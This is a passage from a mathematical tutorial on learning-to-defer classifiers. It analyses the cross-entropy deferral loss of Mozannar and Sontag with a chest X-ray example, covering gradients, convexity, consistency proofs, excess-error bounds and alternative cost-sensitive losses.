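When the expert is wrong, the gradient step is the ordinary cross-entropy step on $K+1$ classes, which raises the true label's score and lowers all the others, including that of $\bot$. When the expert is right, the step moves weight toward both the true label and $\bot$, and the scores of the wrong labels fall twice as fast as when the expert is wrong.

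The pneumonia image that illustrated cross-entropy had logits of 2, 1 and 0 for normal, pneumonia and effusion. Add a deferral logit of 1.5. The softmax outputs are 0.474, 0.174, 0.064 and 0.287, so before the step the system answers "normal", which is wrong. One step of size 1, with the logits free to move, has the following effect:

| | normal | pneumonia | effusion | $\bot$ | System's action |
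|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 | normal |
| After, expert wrong | 1.53 | 1.83 | −0.06 | 1.21 | pneumonia |
| After, expert right | 1.05 | 1.65 | −0.13 | 1.93 | defer |

With natural logarithms, the loss falls from 1.75 to 0.89 in the first situation and from 2.99 to 1.95 in the second. Both steps correct the mistake. The pneumonia logit rises in both situations, while the deferral logit rises from 1.50 to 1.93 if the radiologist is right and falls to 1.21 if the radiologist is wrong.

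In a real network, all images share the same weights, so a step on one X-ray also shifts the logits of similar ones. If the radiologist is right on 6 out of 10 such images, any upward pull on $g_\bot$ comes from those six, and the other four only push it down. $g_\bot$ therefore comes to track her reliability on that kind of image without a second model. The average derivative at $x$ is $(1+q(x))\,p_\bot-q(x)$ for $\bot$ and $(1+q(x))\,p_i-\eta_i(x)$ for label $i$. Setting these to zero gives the minimiser.

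When both the classifier and the expert are right about an image, the gradient step can lower the logit of the correct label. Suppose the network already gives the true label an output of 0.9 and $\bot$ an output of 0.05, and the expert is right. The derivative for the true label is $2\times 0.9-1=0.8$, so the step lowers its logit. The derivative for $\bot$ is $-0.9$, so its logit rises. If training could fit this one case exactly, the two outputs would meet at 1/2 each. The system loses nothing on this case, because either action would be right, but training has partly undone a good answer. Mozannar and Sontag describe the learner in such a case as facing two opposing decisions, and they offer an optional weight $\alpha$ that makes the label's term count for less.

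The cases that the expert gets right also have twice the total weight of the others, because $W=2$ instead of 1. With several experts, each with a separate deferral class, every correct expert would add another unit, so the imbalance could exceed two to one. Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues, in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, separate this weighting from consistency, which fixes the target that the loss reaches over the whole population but not how the gradient is distributed during training. They trace several failures of systems with many experts to treating labels and experts as actions in one set of scores.

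### Convexity in the logits

A convex function has no false valleys, so any point where its gradient vanishes is a global minimum. In the rewritten form of $\tilde L_{CE}$ above, the first term is linear in the logits, so only the second can curve. Moving the logits in a direction $v$ (that is, replacing $g$ by $g+tv$ and varying $t$) gives the second derivative

$$W\Big(\sum_i p_i v_i^2-\Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2\Big).$$

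The bracket is the variance of a quantity that takes the value $v_i$ with probability $p_i$. The variance and $W$ are both nonnegative, so the loss is convex. The variance is zero only if all the $v_i$ are equal, which corresponds to adding the same number to every logit. This shift doesn't change the softmax outputs, so the outputs at the minimum are unique.

Convexity in the logits carries over to the model's weights only if the logits are linear in the weights. For a linear model, minimising $L_{CE}$ is multinomial logistic regression with $K+1$ classes, so a standard solver finds the minimum. For example, a hospital with a table of patient measurements could add the extra rows labeled $\bot$ and fit an ordinary classifier with existing software. For a deep network, the loss is not convex in the weights, just as plain cross-entropy isn't.

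A solver can quickly find the best linear model under $L_{CE}$, but that model need not have the fewest system errors, even when an error-free pair exists. The easy optimisation problem is therefore consistent with the hardness result for linear boundaries.

### The upper bound and the base of the logarithm

Mozannar and Sontag state that $L_{CE}$ is an upper bound on the system loss. Since $L_{CE}$ is never negative, it is enough to check the cases where the system is wrong. The argument for plain cross-entropy carries over, with $\bot$ as one more class. If the classifier gave a wrong label, or the system deferred to an expert who was wrong, the output for the chosen action is at least $p_y$, so $p_y\le 1/2$. Their proof then concludes that $-\log p_y\ge 1$.

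In the last step, the bound holds with base-2 logarithms, since $-\log_2(1/2)=1$, but fails with natural logarithms, since $-\ln(1/2)\approx 0.693$. For example, suppose the outputs are 0.48 for "normal", 0.46 for the true label "pneumonia", and 0.03 each for "effusion" and $\bot$, and the expert is wrong. The classifier answers "normal", so the system loss is 1, while $L_{CE}$ is 1.12 in base 2 and 0.78 with natural logarithms. The theorem is correct if "log" means base 2, or if the natural-log loss is multiplied by $1/\ln 2\approx 1.44$.

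The base of the logarithm hardly matters for training. Using base 2 instead of the natural logarithm multiplies the whole loss by about 1.44, so the minimiser stays the same. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to making the learning rate 1.44 times as large. The Adam optimiser almost cancels the factor because it rescales each gradient by its recent size. If the training objective also penalises large weights, the base slightly alters the balance between the loss and the penalty, which tuning the penalty can correct.

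Even in base 2, the bound gives little information about the actual error rate. When the expert is right, $p_y$ and $p_\bot$ sum to at most 1, so their product is at most 1/4 and the loss is at least 2, even if the system makes no mistakes. If the expert is right on a share $s$ of the cases, the average $L_{CE}$ is therefore at least $2s$. When the expert is right at least half of the time, the bound is at least 1 and gives no information, since an error rate cannot exceed 1.

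Subtracting $2\cdot\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ from the loss of each case repairs most of this. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the network, so the gradient is unchanged. With base-2 logarithms, the result is still an upper bound on the system's error. When the expert is right, the system can err only if the classifier predicts a wrong label. That label's output is at least as large as both $p_y$ and $p_\bot$, so $p_y p_\bot$ is at most 1/9 and the loss is at least $\log_2 9=3.17$. Subtracting 2 leaves 1.17, which is still above 1. If the expert is right on 80% of cases, an average $L_{CE}$ of 1.9 gives no useful bound on the error rate, but the corrected average of 0.3 bounds it at 30%.

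With natural logarithms, this floor is $2\ln 2=1.39$ for each case that the expert gets right, so with the 80% expert the average loss cannot go below 1.11. If the training loss flattens out near that value, the network may have fitted the data almost perfectly.

### Training and prediction in practice

Turning an existing classifier into one that can defer takes an extra output and a change of loss. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag used a standard image network with 11 outputs, the last of which was $g_\bot$. They also tried a separate network for $g_\bot$ and saw identical results. Training needs the archive of triples $(x,y,m)$:

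```
for each batch of cases (x, y, m):
    g     = network(x)              # K+1 logits, the last one for ⊥
    logp  = log_softmax(g)          # over all K+1 logits
    right = 1 if m == y, else 0
    loss  = -logp[y] - right * logp[⊥]
    take a gradient step on the average loss of the batch
```

Two details in this code are easy to get wrong. The softmax has to run over all $K+1$ logits, because raising $p_\bot$ lowers the label outputs, and vice versa, only if they share a denominator. Computing the log-softmax in one operation is also safer than taking the softmax and then its logarithm. In 32-bit arithmetic, an action's softmax output rounds to zero if its logit is more than about 104 below the highest one, and the logarithm is then minus infinity.

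Prediction uses the logits directly, without the softmax:

```
g = network(x)
k = the label with the highest logit among the K labels
if g[⊥] >= g[k]:
    ask the expert and return her answer
else:
    return k
```

Training uses the expert's answer $m$ for every case, but prediction uses it only for deferred cases. Training uses $m$ only to check whether it equals $y$, so an archive that recorded "right" or "wrong" for each image would work as well for training as one with the radiologist's full answers.

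Archives often lack the expert's answer for most cases. Setting `right` to 0 for those cases would make the loss treat the expert as wrong, so the system would learn to defer too rarely. Mozannar and Sontag suggest fitting a small model on the cases with answers to predict whether the expert errs, then using its predictions to fill in `right` for the rest.

The comparison of $g_\bot$ with the best label fixes how many cases the system defers, and a hospital may need a different number. For their chest X-ray experiments, Mozannar and Sontag computed a score for each image,

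$$s(x)=g_\bot(x)-\max_{y} g_y(x),$$

and deferred the images with the highest scores until the classifier had the coverage they wanted. The prediction code above defers whenever $s(x)\ge 0$. Suppose four images have scores of 1.2, 0.3, −0.4 and −2.0. The default rule sends the first two to the radiologist. If she has time for only one image in four, a threshold of 1 sends her just the first. Changing the threshold needs no new training, though in this case the network has learned from a loss that assumes she is always available.

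For the X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag trained for three epochs (passes through the data) with plain cross-entropy on the labels, then for one epoch with the deferral loss and a tuned $\alpha$. Using $L_{CE}$ for the first three epochs gave similar results. The code for Verma and Nalisnick's *OvA L2D* (2022) builds on the 2020 release and has an option to switch between the softmax loss and their own alternative, which treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question. The default $\alpha$ is 1, which makes the softmax loss equal to $L_{CE}$.

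## Proof that minimising the loss gives the best rule

Among X-rays that look like $x$, the average gradient of $L_{CE}$ is zero at exactly one set of softmax outputs. Theorem 1 of Mozannar and Sontag's paper states that a network with these outputs for every image makes the same decisions as the Bayes pair $h^B$ and $r^B$. The previous section covered the theorem's other claims, that the loss is convex and bounds the system loss from above. The proof finds the best outputs for a single image and then checks which is largest.

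### One image at a time

Let $R_x(p)$ be the average of $L_{CE}$ over all cases that look like $x$, for a network with outputs $p$ at $x$. The network's expected loss is the average of $R_x(p(x))$ over all images. If the logits can be any function of $x$, we can minimise this loss at each image separately, as in the derivation of the Bayes rule. The proof ends with a formula for the best logits at $x$, and applying it to every image defines a single function. This function only has to be measurable, meaning that its average over the population makes sense, and it is measurable because $\eta_y(x)$ and $q(x)$ are. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) has a proof with the same structure for a related loss. It proves the result at a single input, then gets consistency by assuming that the scores can be any measurable function.

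### The expected loss at one image

Fix an image $x$. The outputs $p$ are then fixed too, and only the true label $y$ and the expert's answer $m$ vary from case to case. The term $-\log p_y$ averages to $-\sum_y \eta_y(x)\log p_y$. In the second term, $\log p_\bot$ is a constant and $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ averages to $q(x)$. This gives

$$R_x(p) = -\sum_{y=1}^{K}\eta_y(x)\log p_y\;-\;q(x)\log p_\bot .$$

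The proof requires no assumptions about the expert. She may use the patient's record, and her accuracy may depend on the true label. On the image with $\eta=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, suppose the radiologist is right on 70% of the normal cases and on half of the pneumonias and effusions. Then $q = 0.5\times0.7+0.3\times0.5+0.2\times0.5=0.6$. A colleague who gets 90% of the normal cases, half of the pneumonias and none of the effusions right also has $q=0.6$. The expected loss and the best system error are the same for both.

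### Where the expected loss is smallest

The average derivatives from the previous section, $(1+q)p_i-\eta_i$ for label $i$ and $(1+q)p_\bot-q$ for $\bot$, are zero when

$$p^*_i=\frac{\eta_i(x)}{1+q(x)},\qquad p^*_\bot=\frac{q(x)}{1+q(x)}.$$

These outputs are positive if $\eta_i$ and $q$ are, and they sum to 1, so a softmax can produce them. Since $R_x$ is convex in the logits, any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum.

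For the image with $\eta=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and $q=0.6$, the best outputs are 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.125 for the three labels and 0.375 for $\bot$. In the copied data from the previous section, ten such images contribute ten rows with their true labels (five normal, three pneumonia, two effusion) and six more rows labelled $\bot$. The best outputs are each label's share of these 16 rows (5/16, 3/16, 2/16 and 6/16).

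Mozannar and Sontag take the derivatives in two rounds, first with respect to the label logits, with $g_\bot$ held fixed, and then with respect to $g_\bot$. The first round is enough, because once every label output equals $\eta_i/(1+q)$, the label outputs sum to $1/(1+q)$ and $p_\bot$ must be the remainder, $q/(1+q)$. Holding $g_\bot$ fixed loses no generality because the outputs depend only on differences between logits.

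Their last formula mistakenly sets $q/(1+q)$ equal to a fraction whose denominator sums over the labels but omits $\bot$. Taken literally, it would give $p_\bot=0.273$ in the example, and the four outputs would sum to 0.898 instead of 1. The result is correct with the full denominator. With the shorter denominator, the fraction equals $q$, a fact used below.

A second proof avoids derivatives. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities $p$ is from another set $p^*$:

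$$D(p^*\,\|\,p)=\sum_i p^*_i\log\frac{p^*_i}{p_i},$$

where terms with $p^*_i=0$ count as zero. It is never negative. Since $\log t\le t-1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t=1$,

$$-D(p^*\,\|\,p)=\sum_{i:\,p^*_i>0} p^*_i\log\frac{p_i}{p^*_i}\ \le\ \sum_{i:\,p^*_i>0}(p_i-p^*_i)\ \le\ 0,$$

and both inequalities are equalities only when $p=p^*$. Now replace $\eta_i$ by $(1+q)p^*_i$ and $q$ by $(1+q)p^*_\bot$ in the expected loss:

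$$R_x(p)=-(1+q)\sum_i p^*_i\log p_i=-(1+q)\sum_i p^*_i\log p^*_i+(1+q)\,D(p^*\,\|\,p).$$

The first part doesn't depend on the network. The excess loss at $x$, meaning the amount by which $R_x(p)$ exceeds its lowest value, is therefore

$$e(x)=(1+q(x))\,D(p^*\,\|\,p).$$

It is zero only at $p=p^*$. In the example the lowest value is 2.088 with natural logarithms, and any other outputs give more.

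### The largest output gives the Bayes decision

The $K+1$ best outputs for an image have the same denominator, so they are in the same order as $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ and $q$. The label with the largest output is therefore the most probable label, which is $h^B(x)$. The output for $\bot$ is at least as large as every label output exactly when $q(x)\ge\max_y\eta_y(x)$, which is the condition for $r^B(x)=1$. This proves the theorem. In the example, the output for $\bot$ is 0.375 and the largest label output is 0.3125, so the system defers.

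When $q(x)$ equals the largest class probability, the largest optimal outputs tie, and a trained network will break the tie more or less at random, which doesn't change the expected error. The same happens when two labels tie for most probable. Minimisers can also differ on images that never occur. So, on almost every image, a minimiser chooses an action with the lowest expected error.

If a class has probability zero, no finite logits minimise the loss, but they can bring it as close to the infimum as we like. Suppose that effusion is impossible on some image, so that $\eta=(0.7,0.3,0)$, and $q=0.6$. The best outputs are 0.4375, 0.1875, 0 and 0.375, but a softmax output is always positive. If the output for effusion is 0.01 and the others shrink by 1% to make room, the excess loss is $-1.6\log 0.99=0.016$, and it falls roughly in proportion to the output for effusion. Mozannar and Sontag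 state in their theorem that the infimum is attained, which holds only if every probability is positive or if we allow a logit of minus infinity.

The decision is unaffected, since an action with probability zero is never the best one. The argument about one image at a time also still holds. For a small $\varepsilon > 0$, the logits $\log\max(\eta_i(x),\varepsilon)$ and $\log\max(q(x),\varepsilon)$ define a single function with finite values, whose excess loss is at most $(K+1)\varepsilon$ at every image. The network can therefore get within any chosen distance of the minimum, even when some probabilities are zero.

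### The same proof for any costs

By Proposition 1 of the same paper, the general loss $\tilde L_{CE}$, with weights $w_i=\max_j c(j)-c(i)$, is convex, and the action with the highest logit at its minimum has the lowest expected cost.

Let $\bar w_i(x)$ be the average of $w_i$ over cases that look like $x$, and let $\bar W(x)$ be the sum of these averages over all $K+1$ actions. The expected loss at $x$ is $-\sum_i\bar w_i\log p_i$, and its derivative with respect to $g_i$ is $\bar W p_i-\bar w_i$. Setting this to zero gives $p^*_i=\bar w_i/\bar W$. The divergence argument also goes through unchanged, with $\bar W$ in place of $1+q$:

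$$-\sum_i\bar w_i\log p_i=-\bar W\sum_i p^*_i\log p^*_i+\bar W\,D(p^*\,\|\,p).$$

The largest output belongs to the action with the largest average weight. That weight is

$$\bar w_i(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j c(j)\,\big|\,x\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[c(i)\,\big|\,x\big].$$

The first term is the same for every action, so the action with the largest weight has the smallest expected cost, which completes the proof. With the 0-1 costs of deferral, $\bar w_i=\eta_i$, $\bar w_\bot=q$ and $\bar W=1+q$, so Theorem 1 is a special case.

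Mozannar and Sontag's proof divides by $\bar W$, which could be zero. Since no weight is negative, this happens only if all the actions cost the same in every case with input $x$. The loss is then zero whatever the network does, and every action is equally good. This can't happen with the 0-1 costs of deferral, where $\bar W$ is at least 1.

### From a small excess loss to a small excess error

Training stops near the minimum, so we also need to know how many unnecessary errors a network makes when its expected loss is slightly above that minimum.

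At an image $x$, let $a$ be the action with the highest output $p_a$, which the system takes, and let $b$ be the action that the Bayes rule takes. Action $i$ is right with probability $(1+q)p^*_i$, so the excess error at $x$ is $(1+q)(p^*_b-p^*_a)$. The network preferred $a$, so $p_a\ge p_b$, and therefore

$$p^*_b-p^*_a\ \le\ (p^*_b-p_b)+(p_a-p^*_a)\ \le\ \sum_i|p^*_i-p_i|.$$

The system can choose wrongly only if its outputs are far enough from the best ones to reverse the order of two actions. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the total difference by the divergence:

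$$\sum_i|p^*_i-p_i|\ \le\ \sqrt{2\,D(p^*\,\|\,p)}.$$

Putting these together, with $D=e(x)/(1+q)$ and $q\le 1$, the excess error at $x$ is at most

$$(1+q)\sqrt{\frac{2\,e(x)}{1+q}}=\sqrt{2(1+q)\,e(x)}\ \le\ 2\sqrt{e(x)}.$$

The average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, so for the whole population

$$L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r)-\inf_{h,r}L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r)\ \le\ 2\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(g)-\inf_g\mathcal{E}(g)},$$

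where $\mathcal{E}(g)$ is the expected $L_{CE}$ with natural logarithms. If the excess loss goes to zero, so does the excess error, so $L_{CE}$ is Bayes-consistent.

Suppose that a trained network gives the example image the outputs $p=(0.36,0.18,0.12,0.34)$. They are close to the best outputs, but the first is the largest, so the system answers "normal" instead of deferring, which gives an excess error of 0.1. The divergence is 0.00528, so the excess loss $e(x)$ is $1.6\times0.00528=0.00845$. The bound $2\sqrt{e(x)}$ on the excess error is 0.184, and the sharper form with $q=0.6$ is 0.164.

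The constant 2 can't be improved. Suppose the expert is always right on some image and the most likely label has probability 0.9. The best outputs are 0.5 for $\bot$ and 0.45 for that label. If the network instead outputs about 0.475 for both, with the label slightly higher, the system classifies the image itself and has an excess error of 0.1. The excess loss is 0.00263, so the bound is 0.103.

The square-root bound can be loose when the choice between actions is clear. Suppose that a wrong choice at any image raises the error by at least $\gamma$. A wrong choice with excess error $\Delta$ has an excess loss of at least $\Delta^2/4$, which is at least $\gamma\Delta/4$ because $\Delta \ge \gamma$. The excess error is therefore at most $4/\gamma$ times the excess loss. With $\gamma=0.1$ and an excess loss of 0.0001, this gives a bound of 0.004, whereas the square-root bound gives 0.02.

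A hospital can't evaluate either bound from its training curves. On images like the example, the average loss is 2.097 for the network that answers "normal" and 2.088 at the minimum. The hospital sees only 2.097, and it can't calculate the excess of 0.009 because the minimum depends on $\eta$ and $q$, which nobody knows.

### Published bounds

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong) proves a bound for a family of deferral losses. If a surrogate loss for ordinary classification has a bound of this kind, so does the corresponding deferral loss. For the cross-entropy version with $n_e$ experts, the paper's simplified constant is $\sqrt2\,(n_e+1)$, which is $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$ for one expert.

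In the derivation above, $1+q$ appears both outside the square root and, as a divisor, inside it. The extra factor of $\sqrt2$ arises because Mao and colleagues bound the two separately, using 2 for the outer one and 1 for the inner one, although $1+q$ can't equal both for the same image.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* gives the bound $2\sqrt{C_0\,e}$ for an excess loss $e$ when all costs lie between 0 and $C_0$. With 0-1 costs, this matches the bound derived here.

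| Bound | Value for the example |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{2(1+q)\,e}$ | 0.164 |
| $2\sqrt{e}$ | 0.184 |
| $2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{e}$ (Mao and colleagues) | 0.260 |
| True excess error | 0.100 |

For general costs, the argument through all $K+1$ outputs gives $\sqrt{2\bar W e(x)}$, and $\bar W$ can grow with the number of labels. It is better to look only at the two actions whose order the network reversed. Let their average weights be $u$ for the better action and $v$ for the one that the system took. Among all outputs that put the worse action level or ahead, the excess loss is smallest when the two outputs are equal and all the others are at their best values. It is then

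$$u\log\frac{2u}{u+v}+v\log\frac{2v}{u+v}\ \ge\ \frac{(u-v)^2}{2(u+v)},$$

where the inequality is Pinsker's for two outcomes. The excess cost is $u-v$, and neither weight can exceed $C_0$, so the excess cost is at most $2\sqrt{C_0\,e(x)}$ however many labels there are.

### When the model cannot be any function

The first step of the proof fails for a restricted model. One set of weights determines the outputs for all images, so weights that lower the loss on some images may raise it on others. Minimising the total loss then requires a compromise between images, and the proof does not guarantee that the resulting outputs order the actions correctly.

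The square with four clusters, where the expert is unreliable only on the left, shows how badly this can go. Give the model three logits that are each linear in the two coordinates, which is enough for the error-free system described earlier. Minimising the expected $L_{CE}$ over all linear logits gives these outputs instead:

| Cluster | Share of cases | True label | $p$(normal) | $p$(pneumonia) | $p_\bot$ | System's action |
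|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 20% | pneumonia | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.333 | normal (wrong) |
| Bottom left | 20% | normal | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.333 | pneumonia (wrong) |
| Top right | 30% | normal | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | defer (right) |
| Bottom right | 30% | pneumonia | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | defer (right) |

The system is wrong on 40% of cases, whereas sending every case to the expert would give an error of 20%. The solver found the lowest average loss that linear logits allow, 1.887. One error-free model has a higher average loss, 2.921. Its deferral logit is 0 everywhere, and its label logits are 3 (true) and 1 (wrong) on the left, and −3 (true) and −1 (wrong) on the right.

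The cause is the term $-\log p_y$, which $L_{CE}$ includes for every case, even those that the system defers. A single line has to separate "normal" from "pneumonia" on both sides of the square, but the two classes are the opposite way round on each side. The right-hand side has 60% of the cases, so the loss is lower when the line fits that side, although the system never uses its own labels there. Unrestricted logits would give the true label a probability of 0.667 in both left-hand clusters and make no errors. $L_{CE}$ therefore lacks realizable consistency, the property that minimising a loss finds an error-free model whenever the family contains one.

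Mao and colleagues have a bound that remains true for restricted models. It compares the trained model with the best one in its family $\mathcal H$ and adds a term called the minimizability gap. For a loss $\ell$ this is

$$\mathcal M_\ell(\mathcal H)=\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\,\ell(h,x,y)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\,\ell(h,x,y)\Big].$$

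The second term lets the model use different weights for each image, so the gap measures how much the loss increases when the model must use the same weights for every image. It is zero when $\mathcal H$ contains all measurable functions. In the square, the lowest losses for each cluster taken alone average 1.214, so the gap for $L_{CE}$ is $1.887-1.214=0.673$. With a perfectly trained linear model, the bound on the excess error is $2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{0.673}=2.32$, which is correct but uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

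The gap can be much smaller than the approximation error, which compares a family's best model with the best function of any kind and is the usual measure of the family's limitations. Mao and colleagues give an example with ordinary two-label classification, an exponential loss, labels that $x$ determines completely, and scores that can take any value between $-\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$. The approximation error then exceeds the gap by $e^{-\Lambda}$, which is about 0.135 for $\Lambda=2$. The limit on the scores raises the loss by the same amount on every image, so it does not add to the gap.

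A large neural network is closer to the unrestricted case, but it learns from a finite archive, and the theorem is about the average over the whole population. If no two images in the archive are alike, an unrestricted model can minimise the training loss by memorising each case. Its outputs are then 1 for the true label where the expert was wrong, and 1/2 each for the true label and $\bot$ where she was right. Such a model has learned nothing about $q(x)$ on a new image. The model has to be flexible enough to come near $p^*$ and constrained enough to average over similar cases, and the proof doesn't show how to do both. Mozannar and Sontag's finite-sample bound for two labels doesn't show this either, because it applies to a pair that directly minimises the 0-1 system loss on the archive, and training with $L_{CE}$ doesn't do that.

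### Reading probabilities from the outputs

Solving the formulas for $p^*$ gives the two probabilities back:

$$\eta_y(x)=\frac{p^*_y}{1-p^*_\bot},\qquad q(x)=\frac{p^*_\bot}{1-p^*_\bot}.$$

In the example, the formulas give a class probability of $0.3125/0.625=0.5$ and $q=0.375/0.625=0.6$. Applied to a trained network's outputs $p$ instead of $p^*$, they give estimates. The estimated class probabilities are always positive and sum to 1, because dividing by $1-p_\bot$ amounts to taking the softmax over the labels alone. The estimate of $q$ can exceed 1. At the minimum, $p_\bot$ is at most 1/2 because $q$ is at most 1, but a trained network can output $p_\bot=0.6$, which gives an estimated probability of $0.6/0.4=1.5$ that the expert is right.

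The estimate is most sensitive to errors in the model's output where the expert is most accurate. If she is always right, the correct output is 0.5 and the estimate should be 1, but an output of 0.45 gives 0.82 and an output of 0.55 gives 1.22. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022), Verma and Nalisnick report estimates above 1 in trained models and consider rounding them down to 1. They wanted the estimate to be calibrated, so that the expert is right on 80% of the cases with an estimate of 0.8, for example, but the softmax models they examined were not well calibrated.

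The fault doesn't affect the decision to defer, which depends only on which output is largest. It matters if the hospital wants to use the estimate itself, for example to tell a doctor how reliable a deferral is likely to be.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the problem to the symmetry of the earlier losses, which treat $\bot$ exactly like a label, rather than to the softmax itself. The labels are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to 1, but the expert can be right whichever label is true. Cao and colleagues constructed an asymmetric softmax-based loss that is consistent and gives valid estimates.

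When an image has only one possible label, the best output for that label is 1 in ordinary classification but $1/(1+q)$ here. This falls to 1/2 when the expert is always right, and $\bot$ gets the other half. An output of 0.5 for "normal" can therefore mean that the image is certainly normal, so we have to divide the output by $1-p_\bot$ to get the classifier's confidence.

This makes the decision sensitive to small errors on easy images. If the most likely label has probability 0.99 and the radiologist is right with probability 0.97, the best outputs are 0.503 and 0.492. A small error in training sends the image to the radiologist, which raises the system's error by only 0.02 but still takes up her time. The excess loss from such a mistake can be as small as 0.0001, so training does little to prevent it. Two networks with almost the same $L_{CE}$ and the same accuracy can therefore have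 different coverage.

The order in which a hospital defers images when the radiologist's time is limited also depends on the minimiser. At the minimum, the score $s(x)=g_\bot-\max_y g_y$ equals $\log\big(q/\max_y\eta_y\big)$, so it ranks images by the ratio of the two probabilities. The optimal policy under a limit, which Okati and colleagues derived, ranks them by the difference. Suppose that one image has $q=0.6$ and a best label with probability 0.4, and another has $q=1$ and a best label with probability 0.75. The ratios are 1.5 and 1.33, so the score sends the first image to the radiologist before the second. But deferring the first lowers the expected error by 0.2, and deferring the second lowers it by 0.25. Ranking by

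$$\frac{p_\bot-\max_y p_y}{1-p_\bot}$$

instead gives the right order at the minimum, because this expression equals $q-\max_y\eta_y$ there. In a trained network it inherits the fragility of the estimate of $q$, and it can also exceed 1.

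## Other loss functions for cost-sensitive classification

The 2020 loss weights cross-entropy terms by the costs. Other losses for cost-sensitive classification put the costs elsewhere in the formula, which affects how easily gradient descent finds the minimum, whether the outputs give probabilities, and how a restricted model behaves.

We can compare these losses on one X-ray. It shows pneumonia and the radiologist is right, so the costs of normal, pneumonia, effusion and $\bot$ are $c=(1,0,1,0)$. The logits are 2, 1, 0 and 1.5, as in the earlier training step, and the softmax outputs are 0.474, 0.174, 0.064 and 0.287. All logarithms are natural, and $n=K+1$ is the number of actions, here 4.

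### Costs as weights on an ordinary loss

For this case, $\tilde L_{CE}$ is $-\log 0.174-\log 0.287=2.99$. The loss is convex and consistent, as proved in the previous section. It is less clear how much of it was new in 2020.

Suppose we copy each training case once for every action and give the copy labelled $i$ a weight $w_i$. A classifier that takes action $a$ misclassifies every copy except the one labelled $a$, so its weighted error is $W-w_a$, where $W$ is the total weight. For this error to equal the cost $c(a)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $a$, $w_a$ must be a constant minus $c(a)$. These are the 2020 weights, up to a constant.

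Expanding the data is a much older idea. In *An iterative method for multi-class cost-sensitive learning*, Abe, Zadrozny and Langford (2004) combined data expansion with iterative reweighting and gradient boosting, which builds a predictor by adding up many simple ones. Their method solves multiclass cost-sensitive problems using any algorithm for two-class problems. Mozannar and Sontag do not cite this paper.

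They claim that both the reduction of deferral to cost-sensitive classification and the loss $\tilde L_{CE}$ are new. The 2004 method does not deal with experts, so it does not affect the first claim. The second claim seems fair for a single softmax network trained on one convex loss with a consistency proof, but turning costs into weighted classification was not new.

### Costs as penalties on the scores

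A cost can also act directly, as a penalty on giving a costly action a high score. Lee, Lin and Wahba proposed a loss of this type in 2004 for ordinary classification. With general costs it becomes

$$L_{\text{hinge}}(g,c)=\sum_i c(i)\Big[g_i+\frac{1}{n-1}\Big]_+,\qquad \sum_i g_i=0,$$

where $[t]_+$ is $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the average logit, 1.125, from the four logits makes them sum to zero and gives 0.875, −0.125, −1.125 and 0.375. Of the two costly actions, only "normal" scores above $-1/3$, so the loss is $0.875+0.333=1.21$.

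The loss is convex because the costs are nonnegative, and it is also consistent. Let $u_i=g_i+1/(n-1)$, and let $\bar c_i$ be the average cost of action $i$ given $x$. The $u_i$ sum to $n/(n-1)$, so the positive ones sum to at least that much, and the expected loss given $x$ is at least $n/(n-1)$ times the lowest average cost. A network reaches this value only if every action with a positive $u_i$ has the lowest average cost.

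The excess cost is at most $n-1=K$ times the excess loss. The system takes the action $a$ with the highest score, so $u_a$ is at least the average, $1/(n-1)$. Choosing $a$ instead of the lowest-cost action therefore adds at least $(\bar c_a-\min_i\bar c_i)/(n-1)$ to the expected loss. Pires, Szepesvári and Ghavamzadeh (2013), in *Cost-sensitive Multiclass Classification Risk Bounds*, study bounds of this kind for a surrogate that goes back to Lee, Lin and Wahba, and find them as easy to calculate as in two-class problems. The bound for $L_{CE}$ depends on the square root of the excess loss, so it shrinks more slowly as training approaches the minimum.

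When the classifier and the expert are both right, the loss penalizes neither predicting the correct label nor deferring, so it doesn't lower the correct label's score in favor of $\bot$. However, the scores that minimize the expected loss show almost nothing beyond which action is best. For $\eta=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and $q=0.6$, they are 1 for $\bot$ and $-1/3$ for each label, and they would be the same if $q$ were 0.99. A hospital couldn't use them to estimate the radiologist's reliability or decide which images to send her first.

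Mozannar and Sontag tried another loss of this type before settling on cross-entropy. For two labels, $y=\pm1$, they adapted the 2016 loss of Cortes and colleagues, which has a label score $f$ and a separate score $t$, and defers when $t\le 0$. Without a fee for deferring, the adapted loss is

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{t-fy}{2}\Big)+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\exp(-\beta t).$$

For a constant rejection cost, a constant $\beta$ is enough for consistency. With an expert, the proof needs $\beta=\sqrt{q(x)/(1-q(x))}$, so the hospital would have to know the probability $q(x)$ that the expert is correct on every image before training. This $\beta$ works only where the expert is right at least half of the time. For example, if the more likely label has probability 0.6 and $q(x)=0.3$, the minimiser has a negative $t$ and defers, which raises the error from 0.4 to 0.7.

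### Minimising the expected cost directly

We could also read the softmax outputs as the probabilities of taking each action and minimise the average cost:

$$L_{\text{exp}}(g,c)=\sum_i p_i\,c(i).$$

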